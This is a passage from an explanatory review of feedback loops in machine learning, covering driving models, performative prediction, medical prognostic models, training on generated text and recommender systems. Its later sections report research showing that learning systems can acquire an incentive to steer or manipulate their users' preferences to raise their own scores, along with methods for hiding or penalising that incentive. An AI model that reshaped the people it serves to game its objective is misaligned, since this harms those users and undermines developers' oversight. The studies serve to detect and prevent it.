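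*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of further training a driving model called LTFv6. More cloning cut the model's average distance from the human's path from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but its simulated driving score fell from 26.5 to 12.8. When a separately trained teacher instead corrected the model in situations it had reached itself, its score rose to 41.8, although it strayed farther from the human's path than the cloned model, by 1.67 metres on average. Despite its higher score, the corrected model had at-fault collisions in 23.4% of scenes, compared with 10.2% for the original. For a second model, further cloning did improve driving, but corrections improved it more.

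Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted openpilot, an existing driver-assistance model, and tested it on 433 simulated scenes. Training on human driving logs raised its score from 0.377 to 0.766 out of 1. Further training on situations the model had reached in simulation raised the score to about 0.91, and most of this second gain came from corrections. Another system, DrivoR, beat the adapted model by 93.7 to 88.5 on a recorded-drive test but scored only 0.349 in the simulator. DrivoR had never trained in that simulator, so the comparison partly measures familiarity with it. The adapted model still led, by 0.460 to 0.322, on a different simulator that neither had trained on.

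The corrections covered steering but not slowing down. Scenes that ended with the car leaving the road or its route fell from 56 to 16, while those that ended in an at-fault front collision stayed at 15. Braking would also have been hard to teach in this simulator, because the other cars replayed recorded drives and didn't react. If the car stopped correctly but set off late, one of them could hit it from behind.

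## How a deployed model changes the data it was trained to predict

Unlike cars that replay recorded drives, people react to the models around them, and their reactions can change the outcomes a model predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges that applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends a side road after a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road jams.

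In performative prediction, releasing the model changes how inputs relate to outcomes, so an applicant with the same income and history now has a different chance of repaying. Data from before the release can't show this change, because the release causes it. The compounding errors of a self-driving car are different. They take the car into situations that its data barely cover, but the same turn of the wheel still has the same effect there.

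Economists studied the problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would necessarily influence the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes, then at least one forecast must equal its outcome, because the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. The argument proves that an accurate forecast exists but gives no practical way to find it.

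### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues identify a model by its parameters, θ. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results when model θ is in use. Each data point z usually consists of facts about a person and an outcome, and the loss ℓ(z;θ) measures how wrong the model is about it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

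PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z;θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears in both the predictions and the data. Ordinary machine learning leaves it out of the data because it assumes that the data come from the same source whichever model is in use.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Performative stability is a separate property, and a model can have either one without the other. A model θₛ is stable if

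θₛ minimises E[ ℓ(z;θ) ] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ).

Retraining a stable model on the data it has caused therefore returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can test for stability with data from the model now in use, but confirming that a model is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would cause.

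### When retraining settles down

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain repeatedly on the latest data and release each new model. In an invented example, a website forecasts that θ thousand people will attend a yearly festival. Ten thousand people would come anyway, and each thousand in the forecast changes attendance by a further ε thousand, so average attendance is 10 + εθ thousand. The value of ε is positive if crowds attract people and negative if crowds put them off. The website starts with θ = 0 and retrains each year by setting θ to the last average attendance.

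| ε | First three retrained forecasts | Where they end up |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 10, 19.5, 28.5 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4 | They grow without limit |

With ε = 0.5, the forecast's distance from 20 halves at every retraining. With ε = 1.2, a forecast that is too low leads to larger and larger upward corrections, and retraining never catches up with the crowd the forecasts attract.

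Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition. Retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

If the parameters of two models differ by 1, the data that result from deploying them differ by at most the sensitivity, ε, on average. When a data point moves by 1, the slope of the loss changes by at most β. The smallest upward curvature of the loss around its minimum is γ. A change of 1 in the current model therefore moves the data by at most ε and the slope by at most εβ, which shifts the best next model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, successive models get closer together. For squared error, (z − θ)², both β and γ equal 2, so the limit on ε is 1, as in the table.

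The condition does not limit how far the outcome moves. With ε = 0.95, retraining ends with 200,000 people at a festival that would otherwise attract 10,000. The forecast is then exactly right, but if the site was built for 50,000, the crowd is four times its capacity.

Sharp cutoffs can prevent retraining from converging. Perdomo and colleagues consider an outcome that is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. This would happen if a school helped only students whose predicted chance of graduating was below 50%, and everyone who got help graduated while nobody else did. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1, and every forecast is completely wrong.

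A result from 2026 avoids this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use online algorithms with low regret. Regret is the algorithm's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Suppose the developer keeps all T models and picks one at random for each prediction. On the data that this mixture causes, no single model would do better on average by more than

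regret / T.

For many standard algorithms, regret grows like the square root of T, so running a hundred times as many rounds shrinks this margin to a tenth. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded but assumes nothing about how people react. In the school example, the developer can retrain on all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones. The forecasts then approach one half, and the squared error falls from 1 to about a quarter, the lowest achievable in this case.

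Farina and Perdomo think this explains why common training methods don't usually cause runaway feedback. But an algorithm has to deploy each successive model to learn how people react to it. The search for stability is therefore a series of live experiments on those people, even if each model is trained offline on a fixed dataset.

### Stability and steering

In the festival example, the stable forecast is also the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. It can be read as a loan. Borrowers belong to one of two equally large groups, X = 1 or X = −1. The model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is

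½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the difference that exists without the model and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both set to 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Model | Predicted repayment in the two groups | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone, θ = 0 | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 0.250 |
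| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.33 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's probabilities are wrong, but its error is lower because it exaggerates the difference between the groups. This pushes their actual default rates further apart, which makes each borrower easier to predict but causes more defaults in the weaker group.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of doing well. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement,

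PR(θ) = risk of θ on D(φ) + [ risk of θ on D(θ) − risk of θ on D(φ) ].

They call the first part learning, which means predicting the present world well, and the part in brackets steering, which means moving the world to where prediction is easier. If the bank replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the learning part is 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.188, but the steering part is −0.011, which more than offsets the difference.

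This difference matters for safety. Repeated offline fitting compares models on existing data, so it counts only the first part and would reject the optimal model. Optimising performative risk counts the total, so it rewards steering. A bank could reward steering unintentionally by trying several models on real customers and keeping the most accurate one, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. Offline fitting removes that reward, but the deployed model still influences repayment. Even the stable model moves it from 70% and 30% to 75% and 25%.

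A developer can also reintroduce the reward for steering people without live trials. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes a method that first estimates how the data respond to different models, then chooses the model that does best given that estimate. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that with a good enough simulation of people's reactions, a developer could train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. A closed environment with simulated people can therefore teach a system to steer real ones. Including people's reactions in the score matters more here than whether the training is offline.

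### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

When a model has only a weak influence on the data, a stable model is often close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the parameters of stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. This guarantee is weaker when L is large. Miller and colleagues construct problems in which the stable model is the worst one available, and in some of them retraining reliably leads to it.

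Their example works like a shop that spends effort θ on advertising, which creates demand of 0.75θ. Its profit is effort times demand, minus a cost of θ²/2. At θ = 8, demand is 6 and profit is 48 − 32 = 16. Retraining treats demand as fixed at 6, so it predicts that cutting effort to 6 would raise profit to 18. But when the shop makes the cut, demand falls to 4.5 and profit to 9. The next retraining recommends an effort of 4.5, and further rounds shrink effort and profit toward zero, although each cut was expected to raise profit based on the latest data. The best policy was to advertise as much as possible. In this example β and γ are both 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 meets the condition for convergence.

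Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a developer can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, as long as the predictions influence only the outcomes and not the facts they are based on. This holds for subgroups as well as overall, however suddenly the outcomes respond to the predictions. But calibrated predictions may still explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

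A simple example is an invented town where each person's chance of repaying a loan equals whatever the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 50% for everyone, half of them repay. That forecast is calibrated and stable, but it predicts who will repay no better than a coin toss. If the bank predicts 100%, everyone repays, and if it predicts 0%, everyone defaults. Both forecasts are calibrated, stable and perfectly accurate, so the bank can't use its error to choose between them, even though the outcomes are very different for the town.

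The developer can put the desired outcome into the loss, for example by scoring a model on how many people repay. Someone then has to decide whether that is the right outcome to steer toward, which can't be determined from the model's stability or accuracy.

### Accurate medical predictions that harm patients

Hospitals use models that predict outcomes to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But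 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it was helping.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without treatment, the slow-growing group still has 60 survivors, but the fast-growing group has only 20. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The hospital's use of the model leads to 20 more deaths, which raise the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

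The formal result covers a simple case with one treatment and one yes-or-no feature that divides patients into two groups, whose proportions stay the same. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and under the new policy it treats only one group. If treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, the AUC can't fall after the hospital introduces the model. The model harms a group if the hospital withdraws a treatment that was helping that group or starts one that makes its outcomes worse. Both conclusions hold however well the model predicted the old records.

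Because only one group's treatment changes, a shift in AUC shows whether that group got better or worse, but how to interpret the shift depends on the situation.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
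| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments, in which models could be harmful even when treatment effects weren't extreme, and the harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The experiments used no patient data, so they show that a harmful model can look accurate but don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

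In the example, a calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But a model that saved lives would also fail this check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, it either didn't change treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

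Retraining makes the harm harder to find. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the next year's records would match the prediction. The model would be calibrated and stable. But the recent data would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could learn from those data alone that treatment would have helped them.

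*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a feedback loop involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors reserve ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't receive it, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, nobody finds out that it could now save such patients.

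Useful models can appear inaccurate for the same reason. If a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate, which could lead hospitals to abandon them. A model retrained on these records without information about the treatment could also learn to rate such patients as low risk.

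*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Another is to predict what would happen to a patient with and without treatment. With ordinary records, this requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, the same difficulty as with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a randomised trial the best test, but such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

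### When a policy changes the rules

The same idea applies to systems that choose a sequence of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a new policy changes which situations arise, but not the probability of what follows a given action in a given situation. In performative reinforcement learning, these probabilities depend on the policy in use. For example, a household that trusts its heating controller may stop closing the windows at night. The same temperature reading and boiler setting then lead to a colder house than they did in the log.

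This breaks an assumption behind both offline training and off-policy evaluation, so even a log with perfect coverage could be inaccurate for the house once the trusted controller is in it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Mandal and colleagues extended the theory to this setting in 2023 and proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment isn't too sensitive to policy changes. As with predictions, a stable policy is only the best response to the conditions it has produced.

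People may also react slowly, or to everything a system has done in the past. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. In this setting, the result guarantees that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss than the sequence of deployed models on the data that actually arose. The guarantee doesn't cover what would have happened if another model had been in use from the start.

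### What retraining preserves

Most of this theory assumes that a model's influence is small, which isn't true of a website that decides what people see. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that a model influences strongly but doesn't determine completely. The example is the time people spend watching a video:

average watch time = a × quality + b × predicted watch time.

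The prediction matters because the site gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch. Quality is the stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model. If b is greater than 1, plain retraining diverges, as it does for the festival with ε = 1.2. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which penalises large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so it converges whenever b is between 0 and 1 + δ.

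Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and δ = 4. Video A has quality 2 and video B has quality 1, but the first model wrongly predicts 0 for A and 10 for B.

| Retraining | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 0.33 |

After four rounds, the better video is ahead, and the final predictions have the same 2:1 ratio as the qualities. But the model predicts 0.67 units of watch time for A, while people end up watching it for 3.33. If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that when positive feedback is equally strong for every item, this recovers the ranking however strong the feedback is, unless the starting point is exactly opposite to the signal.

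A developer can also work out the strength of the feedback from three successive models. In the festival example with ε = 0.5, the forecasts 0, 10 and 15 rise by 10 and then by 5. The second step divided by the first is 0.5, which is ε, so the developer can calculate the final value of 20 without waiting for it. This works only if nothing else changes from year to year.

The ranking result has a similar weakness, because it holds only if every video benefits equally from a high prediction. If b is 1 for A but 3.5 for B, perhaps because people watch B when they see others watching it, the final predictions are 0.50 for A and 0.67 for B, so the worse video permanently ranks higher. The stable signal is also just whatever attracts people independently of the model, which could be a video's quality or its power to make them angry, so it may not be worth preserving.

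### Models trained on text that earlier models wrote

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* warns that errors and biases, such as a bias against consumers in legal tools, could compound from one generation of models to the next. The result depends on whether generated text replaces the original data or is added to it.

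When each model's training data is replaced with the previous model's output, information disappears by chance, and rare material tends to go first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from a given training set. If the model that trains on that set never produces the phrase, no later model can learn it.

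The same contrast appears in a simple calculation. Suppose the first model estimates an average from n real measurements, and each model then generates n artificial measurements scattered around its own estimate. If every model learns only from its predecessor's output, the errors accumulate, and the typical error of the hundredth model is 10 times that of the first. If each model instead learns from everything produced so far, including the original measurements, each new batch has less influence than the one before. The hundredth model's typical error is then only about 1.3 times the first one's, although 99% of its data are artificial.

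Experiments and theory on generative models support the same conclusion. Hardt cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, who found that repeated training on generated text can cause a model to degenerate, an effect called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, can prevent this.

Hardt's own analysis examines whether an error in the first model disappears over repeated rounds of training, assuming unlimited data in each round so that chance has no effect. Suppose each training set consists of 10% fresh text from a good source and 90% text from the latest model. The difference between the model's word probabilities and those of the good source then shrinks by a tenth every round, and about 10% of it is left after 22 rounds. With no fresh text, the first model's error stays the same.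 The error still disappears if the share of fresh text declines slowly enough, but if that share starts at one half and halves every round, about 29% of the original error remains forever.

Keeping all the old data makes this kind of correction much slower. Suppose the developer adds text in the same proportions to a growing pool, and the initial pool is as large as one round's additions. After 22 rounds about 76% of the first model's error is left instead of 10%. In the long run, the error shrinks in proportion to

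t^(−r/(r + g)),

where t is the number of rounds, and r and g are the amounts of real and generated text added in each. With 10% real text, the exponent is −0.1, so reducing the error to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. With equal amounts it takes a hundred times as many.

A developer who keeps the early training data protects rare material from being lost by chance, but also preserves any flaws in that data. Fresh text helps only if it comes from a source that models haven't already influenced. This is becoming harder to establish as people write with the help of models and publish text about how models behave.

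## Recommender systems that learn from their own logs

A recommender that retrains every night on its own log forms a feedback loop over many days, even though each training run is offline. The site logs clicks only on the items it shows, so an early mistake in the ranking can determine what data later models get.

Suppose a news site has two articles, A and B, and readers click on each of them 10% of the time. In the first 100 views of each, A happens to get 12 clicks and B gets 8. A gap at least this large occurs by chance about 40% of the time. The site then shows only A. After another 10,000 views, A's measured rate has fallen to about 10%, but B's is still 8% because nobody has seen B since. Every later model trained on this log will rank A above B, however carefully the developer fits it. By then, the log contains about 1,000 clicks on A and 8 on B, which someone could easily mistake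 for a difference in popularity.

Showing an overrated item corrects its score, but an underrated item like B isn't shown, so its score stays too low. If B's true click rate were 11%, the site would lose about one click in every 100 views for as long as it ran the two articles, and the log would contain no evidence of the loss.

### Missing evidence, narrower exposure and changed preferences

The B problem is missing evidence, because the system can't learn how people respond to items it doesn't show. The system can also show a narrower range of items when the evidence is complete. If a reader clicks on football 12% of the time and on science 11% of the time, a system that has measured both rates perfectly may show them only football. Finally, a year of football may change the reader's preferences, so that they no longer want to read about science. Retraining can't repair this, because the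 latest log describes the reader's current preferences correctly and doesn't record whether the system discovered or created them.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a loop in which users' preferences stayed fixed, so any harm had to come from missing evidence or narrower exposure. Ten new items arrived at every step, and each of 100 users picked one item based on their own taste and the item's place in the list. A user would pick the tenth item over the top one only if it seemed about 6.3 times as valuable.

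The experiment compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. In one version, each recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90, using all the data so far. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that can rerun the experiment, says the repeated version adds algorithmic confounding, which means training on behaviour that the algorithm's earlier recommendations have influenced.

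Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's behaviour became by pairing each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had used by the number at least one had used. Two people who each used 50 items, with 10 in common, would score 10/90, or 11%. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each pair's score with the same pair's score under the ideal recommender.

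When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. When they trained repeatedly, all except the random one pushed the overlap above the benchmark. The excess kept growing from round to round, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. The users who got the least value were generally those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbour's.

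The loop also distorts offline tests. A new recommender scores well on a log if it predicts what people clicked when they used the old recommender, so the test favours systems that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site whose public datasets many researchers use. MovieLens recommends films by finding patterns in many users' past behaviour, so other systems that work this way will probably do better on its data.

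Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let preferences change as well. They use "filter bubble" for the narrowing of what a person sees and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on what the person likes. Their simulated user has an interest score μ for each item and clicks on it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ)).

If an item reinforces interest, each click raises μ by a small step and each view without a click lowers it by the same step. With steps of 0.01, a user needs 100 more clicks than non-clicks to go from μ = 0 (a 50% chance of clicking) to μ = 1 (73%).

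Jiang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started if the system never stops showing that item. In simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time, a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly made those interests drift faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn them by trial. Drift was slowest with random recommendations and fastest with a recommender that picked the items whose appeal would grow most quickly, a strategy that also maximised clicks in the long run.

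In this model, better predictions make the drift worse, although developers usually try to improve accuracy when they test on a log. The simulation assumes that exposure reinforces interest, so it can't show that real interests behave this way.

### The incentive to change the audience

The recommender that knew the user's interests changed them by repeatedly showing what the user already liked, although it had no goal of changing them. Krueger and colleagues call a change that a system causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it brake in time. They study when a learner will exploit these shifts to raise its score. Their prediction test showed that an outer loop could undo the protection of ordinary training.

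In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour at more than chance levels, and hidden if it would not. For example, a recommender's incentive to drive away unpredictable readers stays hidden if its training doesn't account for how recommendations change the audience. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect if the learner is too weak to act on it.

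Krueger and colleagues based a second test, for reinforcement learning, on the prisoner's dilemma. An agent plays against its past self, choosing at each step to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. The researchers set the agent to value only the immediate reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, much as a recommender might accept worse predictions today to build a more predictable audience.

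Ordinary learners almost always passed. Agents often failed by cooperating when trained with population-based training, an outer loop that replaces the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. Cooperating on one step gives an agent an advantage on the next, so the agent tends to score well there and the outer loop copies it, even though no single agent is looking ahead. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent copying. Another outer loop, which adjusted agents to increase their total reward over several steps, also revealed the incentive to cooperate.

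Some learners failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning that ignored future rewards cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly defected after defecting, for a reward of −½, and cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0. This made cooperation look about as good as defection. A recommender's log contains a similar correlation, because the system's usual recommendations go mostly to the audience they have built. A model fitted to that log could in principle attribute the audience's predictability to the recommendations.

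To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every step, so a learner that improves its environment leaves the benefit to the next arrival. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The exceptions were small populations with very frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

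Context swapping did not work well on a simulated news site. Putting an article at the top of the page always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers visited more often when the top article interested them more. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

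Krueger and colleagues built these changes into the simulation, so the useful comparison is between recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more change than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. A developer who finds no extra change when testing a weak prototype therefore can't assume that a stronger version won't cause any.

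These results support Krueger and colleagues' warning that offline training may be a brittle way to hide the incentive. The incentive remains when a recommender trains on a fixed dataset, and a developer can reveal it by choosing between finished models based on how they perform with live users.

### Predicting preference changes from old logs

Hiding the incentive doesn't prevent accidental changes like those in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes before release and penalising them in training. A neural network learns from logged lists and choices to estimate what each user will want next. Logs contain choices but not preferences, so the developer has to assume a rule that links them. The network then simulates users under a new recommender, one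 choice at a time.

The developer also needs a standard for judging the predicted changes. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They judge the items a user chose by how engaging those items would be to someone with each set of preferences. If a recommender gets people hooked on something they would not otherwise have wanted, it scores well by their current preferences but badly by both baselines.

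They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences shifted towards whatever they expected to see more of. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. A third also optimised for the long term, but its objective gave equal weight to engagement and the two baseline scores.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
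|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with baseline scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Including the baselines reduced long-term engagement by about 30% but greatly reduced the shift. These recommenders had trained directly on the simulated users, which would require live interaction if the users were real. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-term training inside the network's simulation, which they had built from 7,500 logged histories of ten steps each. The penalty still worked. The three scores summed to 15.5 with it and 3.4 without it.

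The network's estimates were less accurate for the harmful recommender. It estimated that recommender's total at 7.2, more than twice the true 3.4, and the penalised one's at 15.2, close to the true 15.5. The estimates ranked the two correctly, so a developer comparing them would still have chosen the better system. But a developer who checked only whether a single recommender passed some minimum score could have approved the harmful one.

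The unpenalised recommender also learned to shift preferences without encountering the users it would serve. It scored −1.24 when judged by their initial preferences, even worse than the version trained directly on those users.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and real users' preferences depend on much more than a feed. The method also needs logs from varied recommenders, because it has to predict reactions to lists the old system may never have shown. Because it treats unfamiliar changes in preferences as suspect, it may penalise a recommender for helping someone find a hobby they love.

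### Experiments with real users

Chaney and Stewart later joined Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) to test recommendations on people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and the site offered four options after each video. In the slanted version, three of these options shared the political perspective of the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. The average viewing time was 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

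The slanted lists changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned people to video sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and again found no substantial effect.

Yu, Haroon and colleagues measured the feedback loop on YouTube itself in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024). They recruited 2,142 frequent users for a month and analysed the 1,188 who had watched enough videos. For one group, a browser extension played news videos in the background every ten minutes during the second and third weeks, so that YouTube's algorithm would treat them as interested in news.

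| Share of news in this group's videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4, after the background videos stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by YouTube | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

The extra news had no effect on attitudes such as hostility between parties or support for democratic norms. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which didn't measurably change what they watched.

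Yu and colleagues also estimated how strongly recommendations and viewing affect each other. A 1% increase in the share of recommendations that were news led to a 0.16% increase in the share of news watched the next day, while a 1% increase in news watching led to a 0.02% increase in news recommendations. Multiplying the two effects gives about 0.003 for one round of the loop, so a chance increase would almost disappear by the end of it. A loop sustains itself only if that number is at least 1. But recommendations stayed high in the fourth week, which suggests that YouTube's algorithm also relies on older viewing that a day-to-day estimate misses. People may have watched more news that week because they had come to like it or just because YouTube was still recommending it.

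*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources, and about a fifth of users got more than 75%. The researchers also ran an experiment with 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

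Changing the ranking had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People in the treated group were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, so their own choices partly offset the change.

The clearest effect on attitudes comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald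 Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and kept following them after switching back to a chronological feed. Some of the algorithm's influence therefore remains in users' lists of followed accounts, and retraining or replacing the model would not remove it. However, people who had already chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

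The same explanation may apply to an earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues, who moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election and found no effect on political attitudes. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, this result doesn't rule out that the algorithm had an effect when people first encountered it.

### What a few weeks can reveal about years

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers in the X experiment, told PsyPost that the effects were small by conventional standards but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. The University of St.Gallen adds that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

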